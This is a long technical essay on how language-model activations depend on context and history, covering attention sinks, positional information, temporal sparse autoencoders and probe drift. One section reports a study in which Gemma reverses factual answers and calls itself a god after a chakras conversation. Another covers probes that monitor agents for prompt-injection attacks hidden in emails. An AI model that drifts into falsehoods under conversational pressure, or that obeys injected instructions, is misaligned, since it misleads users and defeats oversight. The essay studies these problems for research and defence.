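Edits to the Sokoban plan give some indication of what such a test would find. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped forcing a bad plan on the network, it usually found a better one and followed it. But when two routes were equally good, an edit could lock the agent into either one. Nothing on the board favors either route, so if the agent keeps to one after the edit ends, its hidden state is preserving information about a past event as well as continuing a computation.

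## Do language models represent the same text differently later on?

A transformer can use every earlier token in its context, whereas a recurrent policy has to fit its past into a hidden state of fixed size. The same question may therefore produce different activations near the end of a long conversation than at the start. Under causal attention, later tokens can't affect the activations of earlier ones, so the comparison is between two copies of a text that have different tokens before them.

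### How attention brings in the context

At each position, an attention layer computes three vectors from the current activations: a query, a key and a value. The match between the query at position t and the key at position j determines an attention weight αₜⱼ. The weights for each position add up to 1, and the layer uses them to average the values:

yₜ = αₜ₁v₁ + αₜ₂v₂ + … + αₜₜvₜ

The sum stops at t, which makes the attention causal. The layer multiplies the sum by another fixed matrix and adds the product to the activations at position t. A small feedforward network then processes each position separately.

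Suppose each value is a single number: 4 for "river", −2 for "savings" and 1 for "bank". If the layer's attention weights at "bank" are 0.3 for the preceding word and 0.7 for "bank" itself, the output is 1.9 after "river" (0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1) and 0.1 after "savings". Training fixed the matrices that produce the queries, keys and values, but the attention weights and the values depend on the text. The model still computes a fixed function of its context, so the layer outputs 1.9 every time the model processes "river bank", apart from the rounding differences that server load can cause.

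### A text of identical tokens

Language models encode position in different ways. GPT-2 adds a learned vector for each position to the token's own vector before the first layer. Many newer models use rotary encoding, which rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on its position, so that their dot product depends on the distance between the two tokens. The rotation changes the attention weights but not the values.

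Now suppose the context is one token repeated, and position enters only through the attention weights. Every position has the same value v in the first layer, and an average of identical values is that value:

αₜ₁v + αₜ₂v + … + αₜₜv = v

The attention weights make no difference, so every position passes the same activations to the second layer. The same argument applies there and in every layer above, so the activations at positions 2 and 2,000 are identical and I(A;T) is zero. Gu, Pang and colleagues prove this in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) for rotary encoding, for two other methods that adjust attention scores by distance, and for models with no position encoding. The proof doesn't cover GPT-2, whose position vectors make the values differ.

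Language models tend to direct a lot of attention to the first token, whatever it is, a pattern called an attention sink. Gu and colleagues measured the share of attention heads (the parallel attention computations within each layer) that gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. On ordinary text, the share was 92% in LLaMA2-7B and 77% in GPT2-XL. On a single repeated token, it was 0% in LLaMA2-7B, where nothing distinguished the first token from the rest, but still 62% in GPT2-XL. *Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) similarly found that with repeated tokens, the size and variance of the hidden states in Qwen3-4B and BLOOM were nearly uniform across positions.

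Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, inserted one different token into sequences of one repeated token. In ordinary text, the first token usually has a few extremely large activations in the middle layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, every position had them when all 64 tokens were the same. When the third token was different, only the first two positions kept them. Three of the five models tested responded this way consistently, while in the other two the effect was weaker and depended on the tokens.

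Kiya and colleagues propose that large activations develop where attention returns a single value unmixed with others. The first token of any text meets this condition because it can attend only to itself. To test this on ordinary text, they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself, and the share of heads in Llama-3.2-3B that treated it as a sink rose from 0.1% to 74%. Giving the first token's key a different rotary position lowered that token's share only from 92% to 91%. Much of what distinguishes the first token's activations therefore seems to come from having no earlier tokens to attend to, rather than from its position number.

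### How position gets into the activations

A distinct first token is enough to encode position. Suppose its value is 1, every other token's value is 0, and the layer attends to all positions equally. The output at position t is then the first token's share of the attention:

yₜ = 1/t

An attention head that attends equally to every token so far gives the first token a weight of 0.5 at position 2 and 0.1 at position 10. If the first token has a distinctive representation, an observer can recover the position from the activations, even when the current token is the same at both positions. Many models place a special token at the start of every text, which can serve as this first token.

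*The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves that a causal transformer without position encodings can represent absolute position, and that later layers can use it to compute the distance between tokens. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) describes the 1/t construction, in which the output at position t is 1/t, and notes that it is weaker than what explicit position vectors allow. One difficulty is that telling adjacent positions apart takes more numerical precision later in the text. The outputs at positions 2 and 3 differ by 0.17, while those at positions 100 and 101 differ by only 0.0001.

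Causal attention can also reveal the order of earlier tokens, but this takes two layers. Let the values of A, B and C be 1, 2 and 3, and let each layer simply average what it receives:

| Text | Outputs of first layer | Output of second layer at C |
|---|---|---|
| A B C | 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.5 |
| B A C | 2, 1.5, 2 | 1.83 |

The first layer outputs 2 at C for both orders because it averages the same three numbers. The second layer's output differs between the orders because the first layer computed different averages at earlier positions. If every position could attend to the whole text, all the first-layer outputs would be 2 for both orders, and the outputs of every later layer would also be the same for both. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* (2025) gives the general version of this argument.

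In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) tested whether models can learn positional information without position encodings. Their largest models, which had 1.3 billion parameters and read 1,024 tokens at a time, reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error) of 13.10 without position encodings and 13.05 with learned position vectors. In models that fill in missing words using the text on both sides, removing the encodings raised perplexity from about 4 to 147.

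Probes on the causal model couldn't predict a token's position from the first layer's activations, but they could within four layers. By the middle of the network, they did about as well as probes on the model with position vectors. Their predictions became less precise further into the text, as one would expect if the model relied on something like 1/t, where t is the token's position.

Haviv and colleagues then shuffled the tokens before a randomly chosen one. The loss on that token rose from about 4 to about 11, which they interpret as evidence that the model uses the positional information it acquires. But shuffling doesn't change how many tokens come before the chosen one, so it wouldn't raise the loss of a model that used only that token's absolute position. The result shows that the model depends on the order of earlier tokens, with the caveat that shuffled text is unlike anything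 in training.

Some of this information comes from the architecture rather than training, as with the untrained recurrent networks that seemed to contain time cells. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) found that a probe could predict position from a causal transformer with random, frozen weights and random input vectors, and that it was more accurate with more layers. An average of t independent random values has 1/t of their variance, so attention outputs at later positions, which average more values, vary less.

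Models may still need explicit position encodings to learn to use position well early in training. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) argues that leaving them out limits how fast position-dependent attention patterns can develop, whereas rotary encoding provides such patterns from the start. Some recent models combine both approaches, using layers without position encodings alongside layers that attend only to nearby tokens. *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026) reports that the local layers in these models leave information that the other layers can use to determine how far apart two tokens are.

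### When repetition erases the context

The opening of a text can have less influence as the text grows. If a 5-token prompt precedes 500 copies of one word and attention is uniform, the prompt receives only about 1% of the attention at the last copy. In *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*, Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) prove that as the number of copies increases, the activations at the last copy approach those of the word on its own. The theorem covers position encodings that are bounded and act only on queries and keys, such as rotary encodings. After a short prompt and up to 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla", the output of LLaMA-2's first attention layer clearly moved towards its output for the single word.

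Language models told to repeat a word many times often drift into unrelated text. Yona and colleagues trace this to the mechanism behind attention sinks. The first attention layer marks the first token, and a neuron in a later layer responds to the mark by adding very large values to that token's activations. After many repetitions, the copies resemble a first token, so the first layer marks them too and the neuron adds large values to their activations as well. Setting the responsible neurons to zero removed most of the large activations, and a correction aimed at this mechanism reduced the drifting.

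### Factuality over a conversation

In ordinary conversations, the effect of earlier context doesn't fade, and what that context contains can change how a model represents later text. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues studied this mainly in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They wrote yes/no questions, fed the model each one followed by "Yes" and, separately, by "No", and recorded the activations at the answer. This let them compare the model's representations of both answers, including the one it wouldn't have given. They then trained a linear probe to distinguish factual from non-factual answers to general questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum.

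Researchers trained a probe to distinguish factual answers from false ones, using questions with no conversation before them. They then tested it after a short exchange in which the user declared it "opposite day" and the model answered two questions falsely. In this context, the probe scored false answers to new questions as more factual than true ones. It may have learned to detect the answer that fit the context, which is usually the factual one. For the remaining experiments, the researchers added opposite-day examples to the training data, labeled by whether the answers were actually true, so that the probe had to find a direction that worked in both situations.

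They summarized the results with a margin score. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, with a⁺ the factual answer and a⁻ the non-factual one, then

margin = Σ [φ(q, a⁺) − φ(q, a⁻)]

where the sum runs over all questions in a set. If the factual answer to one question scores 3 and the other scores −2, that question adds 5 to the margin. If a conversation changes the scores to −1 and 2, it adds −3. A negative margin means that the probe ranks the answers the wrong way round overall.

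The researchers placed two existing conversations in the context as though Gemma had taken part in them. One was a published conversation about whether a language model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. In both cases, the margin for questions about the topic started positive and became negative by the end, while the margin for general questions stayed roughly the same. Gemma's own answers followed a similar pattern:

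| Questions | No conversation | After consciousness conversation | After chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% correct | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

Which answers count as "correct" depends on the researchers' labels. In the consciousness set, they label denials that the model has subjective experiences as factual, which is open to dispute. The chakras questions have less ambiguous answers, and that conversation produced the same reversal.

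This amounts to a matched-input test, so a change in the probe's score means the activations have changed. The result was similar when the researchers gave Gemma the user's messages and let it write its own replies, so the reversal didn't depend on whether Gemma had written its side of the conversation. The reversal was somewhat weaker in the 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 and largely absent from the 4-billion one.

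### Content or number of turns?

Content seems to cause the change, rather than the number of turns alone. At the end of the chakras conversation, the margin reversed for the questions about chakras but not for the general questions, even though both followed the same number of turns.

The direction of the change also depended on the content of the conversation. In one script, two language models argued about whether they were conscious. After the first few turns, the margin swung back and forth with the part Gemma was playing, even though the conversation kept getting longer. In another test, the researchers added one exchange to the end of the chakras conversation, where the user asked for a review and the model criticized its earlier replies. The margin for the chakras questions moved most of the way back towards zero but stayed negative. The margin for general questions also shrank, which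 the researchers hadn't expected, but Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

Mentioning a topic isn't enough for a full reversal. When the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model supplied one about a civilization inside the sun, the margin barely changed. A story about a language model becoming conscious changed it more, but still much less than the conversations did. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that activations adapt to the role the model is playing. But the stories also had far fewer turns than the conversations, so this comparison alone can't rule out an effect of the number of turns. Asking the chakras questions after an equally long conversation about something else would be a more direct test.

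The researchers measured the direction the probe found only after the answer was already in the text, so the probe results don't show that the model uses it. In a separate steering experiment, they looked at the activations just before the answer. They found a direction that predicted whether the answer would be "Yes" and pushed the activations along it. With no conversation in the context, this made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to questions on both topics. After the chakras conversation, the same push made "Yes" less likely. After the consciousness conversation, it made "Yes" more likely, as it had with no conversation.

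The same intervention can therefore have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, though this happened in only one of the two cases. The experiments covered few conversations, and the researchers haven't identified the mechanism behind the changes. They also note that asking a question may itself alter the role the model is playing.

### Time that passes outside the text

Position in a text is a count of tokens, not clock time. A model that receives the same context an hour later produces the same activations, unless the software adds a timestamp or another input that changes with time.

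*Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2025) points out that the length of a user's message is a poor guide to how long the user took, since somebody may spend ten minutes on one line or paste in a long document in a second. The length of the model's own output is a better guide to elapsed time, because a given system generates tokens at a fairly steady rate. At 0.02 seconds per token, for instance, 500 tokens take 10 seconds.

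They tested whether models can make this connection by showing them two replies of very different lengths and asking which had taken longer to generate. In the first two conditions below, they told the models that both replies came from the same model running at a constant speed. In the last two, timestamps showed the longer reply taking less time, so the correct answer was the shorter reply. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

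| Model | Text only | Token counts given | Timestamps conflict with length | Conflict, with token counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 66.8% | 92.7% | 26.8% | 12.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.7% | 99.4% | 47.7% | 16.3% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 83.8% | 99.9% | 82.5% | 48.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 91.3% | 99.9% | 74.0% | 40.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 87.9% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 94.3% |
| QwQ-32B | 91.5% | 100.0% | 99.2% | 99.1% |

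Wang and colleagues had models compare two finished texts in the prompt, so the models could answer by judging the texts' lengths. The results support a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that language models can perceive the passage of time. When length and timestamps conflicted, some models relied heavily on length. Qwen-2.5-7B, given token counts, chose the longer reply 87% of the time. The two models trained to reason at length before answering mostly followed the timestamps.

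### Deciding whether information is out of date

Elapsed time matters when a model must decide whether it can still rely on information it looked up earlier. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test of this called TicToc, which covers 76 scenarios, from stock prices that change in seconds to regulations that rarely change. In each conversation, the model has already retrieved information with a software tool, and the user's last question depends on it. The model can answer from the context or call the tool again. The researchers made three versions of each conversation with different delays before the last question, and kept the 3,016 cases in which human judges clearly preferred one of these two options.

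The score averages two rates: how often the model calls the tool when people prefer a call, and how often it answers directly when they prefer a direct answer. Always calling the tool scores 50%, the same as random guessing. Without timestamps, the best of 18 models scored just above 55%. A low score is expected here because the three versions of a conversation are identical without timestamps. If people want a direct answer after a short delay and a new tool call after a long one, a model that behaves the same way both times must get one of them wrong.

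No model scored above 65%, even with a timestamp on every message. Timestamps made most models call tools more often, whether or not people wanted them to. Models also called tools more often in longer conversations, with or without timestamps. Cheng and colleagues suggest that the models treat the number of turns as a sign that information is out of date. Turn count may therefore influence whether a model calls a tool, even though it doesn't explain Gemma's reversals.

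The models evidently received the time information but made little use of it. The Qwen3 models' written reasoning included a timestamp in fewer than 4% of cases. A general reminder to consider elapsed time had almost no effect. Detailed rules with examples helped o3 and o4-mini considerably, but not most of the others. Finetuning smaller models on the human preferences greatly improved every model tried, so the poor scores don't reflect a fixed limit of the architecture.

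### Negotiating against the clock

*Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* reports a similar gap between having time information and using it in negotiations. A countdown of the remaining seconds raised the share of GPT-5.1-chat-latest negotiations that ended in a deal from 4% to 32%. With a limit of 5 to 9 turns instead of a clock, the agents reached a deal at least 98% of the time, so they could negotiate under a limit.

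The agents without a countdown could have estimated the time from the transcript. The program charged each message for speaking time at 150 words per minute and told the agents so, which means that 300 words of dialogue had used up at least two minutes. In follow-up tests in May 2026, the experimenters instructed some agents to make this estimate before each move. The share of negotiations that ended in a deal was as follows:

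| What the agents received | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.1-chat-latest | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total time only | 43.3% | 1.7% | 16.3% |
| Total time and an instruction to estimate what remains | 55.7% | 35.7% | 14.3% |
| Total time and the remaining seconds | 70.3% | 23.7% | 35.3% |

The instruction helped GPT-5.1-chat-latest more than the countdown did, so the model could act on the deadline without a clock but normally didn't. The instruction didn't help GPT-5-mini. Repeating the total time at every turn helped less than the countdown in all three models.

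The countdown may also work partly by creating pressure. In another condition, GPT-5.1-chat-latest received the same note at every turn that the deadline was approaching. The note contained no numbers, yet it led to more deals than the countdown did. More deals therefore don't prove that an agent is tracking time. The countdown's effect also varied widely between models. In the main comparison, it raised GPT-4.1's deal rate from 44.7% to 72.0%, but Qwen3-8B without reasoning stayed at about 31%.

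### A clock outside the prompt

Elapsed time can also reach a model without appearing in its text. Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026), in *ChronoState*, added such a channel to Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. Their program converts the elapsed seconds into 31 numbers, made up of sines and cosines at 15 timescales and one logarithm. It uses these to compute two vectors, γ and β, which adjust the activations h in most layers:

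h′ = h + α(γh + β)

The gate α starts at zero, so the model initially behaves as it did before. The researchers froze the original weights and trained the new components along with a small set of adjustments to the model, about 0.3% of all parameters.

In their test, the prompt describes a situation and the model chooses among four actions. If a stored file is valid for an hour, for example, the model should reuse it after 30 minutes and refresh it after two hours, although the prompt is the same both times. The average accuracy over three training runs was:

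| Source of the elapsed time | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Hidden channel, correct time | 93% |
| Hidden channel, always zero | 55% |
| Hidden channel, time taken from another example | 33% |
| Timestamp in the prompt, with a model trained to use it | 99% |

When the model received the time from another example, it usually chose the action that would have been right for that time. It did so in 88% to 92% of the cases where that action differed from the original correct one and was among the options. This is good evidence that the model uses the time it receives. Like the feedforward policy with a clock in its input, it does not measure time itself, so a wrong time leads to wrong actions.

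The model generalized unevenly, scoring 84% on durations that were absent from training but only 51% on questions about usage quotas, which appeared in training only in combination with other rules. The channel's advantage is that the system can control the time separately from the text, where a user could contradict a timestamp or a long context could make it hard to find. Siavoshian and colleagues don't claim that the channel is better than a timestamp in the prompt, and they recommend ordinary code for simple decisions such as when to refresh a file.

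## What does history dependence mean for interpreting activations?

Researchers often summarize findings about a network with statements such as "this direction represents factuality". A direction is a list of weights w, one per unit, which gives a score s = w·a for the activations a, as in a linear probe. Such a statement means that the score rises with the property, regardless of what else changes. In a feedforward policy, the score is a fixed function of the current input, so researchers can check the claim by trying enough inputs. If activations also depend on history, the same input can produce many different scores, and researchers have to test combinations of inputs and histories.

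### Fixed meaning or changing meaning?

Let X be 1 when the property is present and 0 when it is absent. After a history H, the average score might be

s = g(H)X + b(H)

where b is a baseline and g is the gap between "present" and "absent". On one reading, the direction has a fixed meaning and history only changes the conditions of measurement, so b moves while g stays about the same. On the other, the meaning itself changes. The gap may shrink to nothing or reverse, or the score may start to follow some other property.

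An experimenter can test whether a direction's meaning is fixed or changing in three ways. They can subtract the baseline and check whether the old direction still separates the activations, fit a new probe after the later history and compare its direction with the old one, or push the activations along the old direction at both times and compare the effects on behaviour. Finding similar directions and similar effects is evidence for a fixed meaning, while a reversed gap between the activations or a reversed effect is evidence for a changing one.

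Whether a probe's meaning has changed also depends on how we label it. On "opposite day", the first probe of Lampinen and colleagues reversed if we label it "factual", but not if we label it "fits the context". We can nearly always find a broader label afterwards that keeps the meaning fixed, so the new label should have to predict the probe's scores in contexts that nobody used to devise it.

Steering results depend less on labels. In the chakras conversation, the effect of a push towards "Yes" was reversed. Such a reversal requires nonlinear processing after the point of the push. If a policy's action scores are instead a weighted sum of its hidden units, pushing those units along a direction changes the current scores by the same amount whatever the history.

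### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe looks for a property that the researcher has chosen. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, instead looks for a set of directions that can describe a network's activations, and leaves researchers to work out what each one means. It is a small separate network with two stages:

z = σ(Ea + b)

â = Dz + c

The encoder turns the activation vector a into a longer vector z of feature values. The decoder rebuilds the activations as a weighted sum of directions, the columns of D, which make up the "dictionary". The function σ sets most feature values to zero, for example by keeping only the 20 largest. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to minimize

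‖a − â‖² + βR(z)

The first term is the reconstruction error, and R is a penalty for using many features. Some versions limit the number of features instead.

Suppose the activations are (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could use 3 of the first direction and 4 of the second, or 5 of the third alone. Sparsity favours using the third alone. If the third direction is active mainly in passages about cooking, a researcher may label it "cooking".

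In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) used dictionaries of about 16,000 features for Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model with 2,304 activations at each position. They argue that many features in ordinary sparse autoencoders (SAEs) represent superficial patterns, such as "The" at the start of a sentence, instead of the subject of a passage.

### The independence argument

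Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, trace problems of this kind to how SAEs treat time. An ordinary SAE processes each token's activations separately, and its training objective adds up the penalties for all the tokens. Minimizing that objective is equivalent to finding the most probable feature values under certain prior assumptions. Because a sum of penalties corresponds to a product of probabilities, the prior is

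P(z₁, z₂, …) ∝ exp(−βR(z₁)) × exp(−βR(z₂)) × …

Because the joint probability splits into this product, the features at one token are independent of those at the next under the prior. The expected number of active features is also about the same early and late in a text.

They also prove that if the limit on an SAE's active features is no higher than the number of dimensions in which activations can vary locally, an accurate SAE has to use different sets of features for some neighbouring activations. Smooth movement through a story could then look like a series of unrelated features switching on and off.

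The independence result is correct, but a prior is only a starting assumption, so an SAE's features can still persist from token to token if the activations do. Similarly, someone who estimates each day's temperature separately with a good thermometer will still find that warm days follow warm days. The prior matters most when more than one description fits the activations, as with the two descriptions of (3, 4).

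### How much of an activation comes from context?

To show that the assumption conflicts with real activations, Lubana and colleagues measured dimensionality at each position across many texts. They scaled every activation vector to length 1 and used the effective dimension

d = 1/(λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

where λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the shares of the activations' squared size along perpendicular directions. Two equal shares give a dimension of 2, while shares of 0.9 and 0.1 give about 1.2. The measure rose steadily with position in the text. It stayed nearly constant when they shuffled the positions within each text.

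They conclude that later activations contain more concepts and need more features. But effective dimension is measured across different texts at the same position, so it can also rise because the texts become more varied. Suppose every activation contained exactly one concept, drawn from two equally likely concepts at the start and from ten later on. The effective dimension would rise from 2 to 10, even though each activation would still need only one feature.

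The second measurement approximated the activations at one position as closely as possible with a weighted sum of earlier activations in the same text. With 500 tokens of context, this approximation explained up to 80% of the variance. That is much more than the roughly 22% (500/2,304) that 500 random vectors would explain for a random vector with 2,304 dimensions. A stricter comparison would use 500 activations from an unrelated text, since activations from any two texts have much in common.

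The calculation behind the 80% also chooses up to 500 weights after the activations it has to match are known. The result shows that the current activations resemble combinations of earlier ones, but not that one could have predicted them in advance.

### Splitting activations into predictable and new parts

The method that Lubana and colleagues propose, Temporal Feature Analysis, divides the activations at each token into two parts:

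aₜ = Dpₜ + Dnₜ

Here pₜ contains the feature values that context can supply, and nₜ contains the new ones. An attention layer computes the first set from earlier activations:

pₜ = attention(φ(Dᵀa₁), …, φ(Dᵀaₜ₋₁); φ(Dᵀaₜ))

The function φ encodes each activation vector. The last term is the query, which determines how much weight each earlier token gets, so even the "predictable" part uses the current activations. An ordinary sparse encoder then handles whatever is left:

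nₜ = σ(Dᵀ(aₜ − Dpₜ))

Training minimizes the average of

‖aₜ − D(pₜ + nₜ)‖² + βR(nₜ)

If the activations are (5, 2) and the context supplies (4, 0), the sparse encoder has to describe only the remainder, nₜ = (1, 2). The penalty applies only to nₜ, so the method assumes that new information is independent over time but lets the total activation persist. The researchers acknowledge that even this weaker assumption may be false.

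On web text, the complete method explained 79% of the variance in Gemma-2-2B's activations, the same as the best ordinary SAE. The predictable part made up about 80% of the reconstruction's size but explained only 17% of the variance on its own, while the new part explained 66% on its own. A component shared by all activations would add to the size but not to the variance, so the 80% figure does not mean that context predicts 80% of what changes from token to token.

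The clearest difference between the two parts is speed. The researchers separated the activations for a story into slowly and quickly changing components and compared each with the feature values. On their scale, 1 means that two representations arrange the tokens in the same way:

| Feature values | Similarity to slow component | Similarity to fast component |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAEs | 0.35–0.37 | 0.54 |
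| Predictable part | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| New part | 0.19 | 0.75 |

In 50 artificial stories with abrupt changes of event, the part of the activations predictable from earlier activations was much more similar for tokens in the same event than for tokens in different events. Some similarity between neighbouring tokens is expected anyway, because their predictions use almost the same earlier activations. A running average of ordinary SAE features would be a useful comparison.

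The method also did well on sentences whose grammar is easy to misread, such as "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb. Ordinary SAE features grouped "man" with the words that the misleading reading suggests, while the predictable part linked it correctly to the rest of the sentence. The predictable part's similarities between phrases also changed little in control sentences such as "The sailors man the boat".

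Only one of the main tests changed the model's activations. The researchers assigned a word to each square of a 3 × 3 grid and gave the model a long list of the words in the order a random walk visited them. The words were related only through this list. The predictable part reproduced the shape of the grid, while ordinary SAE features did so only partially. When the researchers replaced the final token's representation with the one for another square, the model's predictions changed to match the grid for four of the nine squares. Using the new part worked for two of those four, and using ordinary SAEs worked for none.

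These results concern the middle layers. In a late layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the new part eventually accounted for most of the reconstruction, and the researchers suggest that ordinary SAEs may be better suited to such layers. Training was also sometimes unstable for Llama models until the researchers changed how the method selects new features.

### Wrong features or inefficient ones?

The independence assumption may make features misdescribe the activations, or it may only make them inefficient, so that they describe the activations accurately but spread lasting information over many short-lived features. The equal reconstruction scores support the second possibility, but accurate reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful features, as the two descriptions of (3, 4) show.

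*Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) tested what ordinary SAEs miss, first by checking whether activations stay aligned with a feature's direction after the feature has been active. This alignment declined roughly as a power of distance, with an exponent of about 0.32 in natural documents and about 0.9 in sequences of unrelated sentences. At 16 times the distance, about 41% of the alignment therefore remains in natural documents and 8% in unrelated sentences. The network keeps information along these directions even though nothing in SAE training requires it.

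They then added each feature's value at an earlier token to the reconstruction of the current one, with a separate weight for each feature. Values from the previous token removed 0.6–0.9% of the remaining error in Pythia-160M, another small language model, and about 0.4% in Gemma-2-2B. Values from unrelated documents didn't help. The small gain makes sense because the current activations already contain much of what the network retains from its context. But the correction used only one earlier token at a time, and each feature's earlier value could change the reconstruction only along that feature's own direction, so it may have missed more complex patterns.

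Their own method gives each feature an adjustable memory:

sₜ = λsₜ₋₁ + (1 − λ)zₜ

The decoder uses the stored value s instead of the current value z. As in the leaky unit, s keeps a fraction λ of its previous value at each token, but here training sets λ separately for each feature. The median λ was about 0.13 in Pythia-160M, so a typical feature loses 87% of its stored value at each token. The median rose with model size, to 0.34 in Pythia-12B. Independence between tokens is therefore a fair approximation for most features in the small model, but a poor one for a minority.

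The features a method finds still depend on its assumptions. Bhalla and colleagues reserved 20% of their features for slowly changing information and trained them to have similar values at neighbouring tokens but different values in unrelated texts. Their method reconstructed activations almost as well as ordinary SAEs, and its features let simple probes identify the subject of an exam question more accurately. They also tested a different assumption about what should persist, pairing each token with a random earlier one instead of its neighbour. With the same language model, accuracy at identifying the source question rose by 11 percentage points and accuracy on parts of speech fell by 10.

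The slow features were also better for steering. Pushing the model along them changed the subject of its text while keeping the text coherent, whereas strong pushes along ordinary features often made the model repeat words. This suggests that ordinary features have a practical drawback beyond inefficiency, at least for anyone who wants to control the subject of a whole passage.

Smoothness can be the wrong assumption too. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) notes that features for concepts often activate at scattered positions, so it trains SAEs on the average activations over a span of text. *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) objects that the method of Bhalla and colleagues still learns to reproduce the activations of individual tokens, and proposes working with chunks of text instead.

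The evidence that ordinary SAEs are biased in which features they find is stronger than the evidence that those features are false. The most likely mistake is to treat an inactive feature as proof that a property is absent. If a "cooking" feature is active on only five words of a recipe, the model may still be tracking the subject on the other words. One could test whether the independence assumption also produces false features by constructing artificial activations from known features, making some of those features persist, and checking which methods recover them.

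The newer methods differ widely in how many parameters they add for this. Luo and colleagues add one per feature, about 16,000 in total, while the attention layer of Temporal Feature Analysis adds about a billion. In Luo and colleagues' comparison on Gemma-2-2B, their own method explained 73% of the variance and Temporal Feature Analysis explained 62%. This conflicts with the results of Lubana and colleagues, who report that Temporal Feature Analysis and ordinary SAEs score equally. Differences in training may explain the conflict, especially for a method that is hard to train, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

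### When the tool has a memory

A method that stores earlier feature values can show history dependence that the network doesn't have. Suppose a feature in a feedforward policy has a value of 1 at one step and 0 at the next. If the method keeps a moving average that starts at 0 and gives the previous average a weight of λ = 0.9, the stored value is 0.1 and then 0.09. If the feature had been 0 at both steps, the stored value would have stayed at 0. A matched-input test on the stored values would therefore find a difference at the second step, even though the network's activations are the same. The test should use the activations themselves, or features computed from the current activations alone.

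Luo and colleagues show how much the tool can contribute. They joined sentences on four subjects and measured how much more similar the slowest features were within a subject than across subjects. The difference was 0.57 for the stored values but only 0.03 for the values computed at each token. Most of the clear division between subjects in that sequence came from the tool adding up weak but real signals over time.

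The encoder of Bhalla and colleagues has no memory of this kind and receives only the current activations. When they joined unrelated texts, some features from an earlier text stayed active in a later one, so something in the later text's activations must have triggered them. It could be information left over from the earlier text, or the later text might have triggered them on its own. Running the later text alone would show which.

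### Using a probe later than it was fitted

Monitoring systems often need a probe to work long after the event of interest. Luo and colleagues studied prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads, such as an email, contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. They gave Gemma-2-2B transcripts of another model acting as an agent, fitted probes at the end of the suspicious text, and applied the same probes up to 350 tokens later. All the attacks in the transcripts had failed, so the probes couldn't succeed by detecting a harmful action.

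Probes on ordinary SAE features and on fast features were the most accurate at first, but their accuracy later fell towards chance. Probes on slow features lost less accuracy. Storage alone may not explain this, because the highest λ among the researchers' example slow features for Gemma-2-2B is 0.918, which leaves about 1.4% of a stored value after 50 tokens. If the other slow features are similar, later activations must have kept renewing them, which the researchers also consider likely.

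They also pushed the monitor's activations along directions built from the probes and asked it whether an injection had occurred. Slow-feature directions had the largest and most consistent effect on its answer. The directions can therefore influence the monitor, but this result does not show whether the original agent used similar information.

When a probe's accuracy falls, the information may have disappeared, moved to another direction, or stayed where it was while the baseline drifted. A new probe fitted at the later time can succeed in the last two cases but not in the first. Checking how the original probe ranks the later activations can help separate those two cases. The area under the curve (AUC) measures this ranking as the probability that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the AUC unchanged, even if a fixed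 threshold no longer classifies the cases accurately.

The following example is invented. A recurrent policy controls a robot, and a probe estimates whether the robot is carrying a glass. The score at step t is

s = 2X + 0.02t + noise

where X is 1 with the glass and 0 without it, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. An engineer fits the probe at step 10. The average scores there are 0.2 and 2.2, so the engineer sets the threshold halfway between them, at 1.2:

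| Step | Average without glass | Average with glass | False alarms | Missed glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 60 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 50% | under 0.01% |
| 110 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 97.7% | under 0.01% |

By step 110, the monitor almost always reports a glass, whether or not one is present. Yet the AUC is about 99.8% at every step, because the averages with and without a glass always differ by 2. The direction still separates the two cases, and only the threshold needs to change. A threshold of 1 + 0.02t at step t would keep both error rates at 2.3%.

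That correction works only if the drift depends on the step number. If the score drifted only while the robot was moving, the engineer would have to track movement instead. Subtracting the average score over the last 50 steps can erase the signal, although it seems more flexible, because the current score is about 0.49 above that average whether the robot has had the glass for all 50 steps or for none of them. It would be safer to measure the baseline in episodes where the engineer knows whether the robot has the glass, at many different steps and after different kinds of behaviour.

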